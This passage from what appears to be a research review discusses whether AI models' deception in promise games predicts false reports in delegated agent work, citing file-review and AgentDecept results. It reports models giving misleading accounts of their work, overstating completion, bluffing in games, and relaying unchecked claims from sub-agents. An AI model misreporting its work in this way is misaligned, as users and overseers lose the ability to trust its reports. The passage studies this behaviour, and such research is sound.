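Many cases from real use are like the last one. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate reports in their data. Delegation makes the cause even harder to determine, because an agent can hand parts of a task to other agents and pass on their claims. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 sometimes passes on these claims without checking them. The report may then be false even though the agent that wrote it had no evidence against it.

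### Do the games predict any of this?

In the one-shot promise games, most models chose much as if they had announced nothing. In the repeated games, a model that was reliable in one game could be unreliable in another. If agents behave the same way, they should make more false reports when success is rewarded and nobody checks, and a low rate of false reports on one task should be weak evidence of a low rate on the next.

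The results from *DecepEval* fit the first prediction. The file reviews fit it less clearly, because nothing in the prompt rewarded a false claim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded work that looked finished, but they didn't test this.

The results fit the second prediction better. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both the file reviews and AgentDecept. They gave misleading reports in 36%, 56% and 85% of all their file reviews, but in only 0%, 15% and 25% of AgentDecept's pressured tasks. A model can therefore get a perfect score in one test and still give misleading reports often in the other. The three models rank in the same order in both tests, which might reflect a lasting difference between them, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

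If results transfer this poorly between two tests of reporting, results from a game about nuclear crises or restaurant bills are unlikely to predict how often an agent files false reports. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two settings, since deception can be an expected part of a social game but is a breach of trust in delegated work. A model might bluff in a game because the rules allow it and still report honestly to a user, or it might keep every promise in a game and then overstate its work because it lost track of what it had done.

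None of these agent studies tests whether a model's behaviour in games predicts its reports to users. SPADE-Bench is the closest to the games in design. Smyth and colleagues describe it as comparing the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. The message comes before the action, as in the promise games, but the agent is doing a job instead of playing against somebody.
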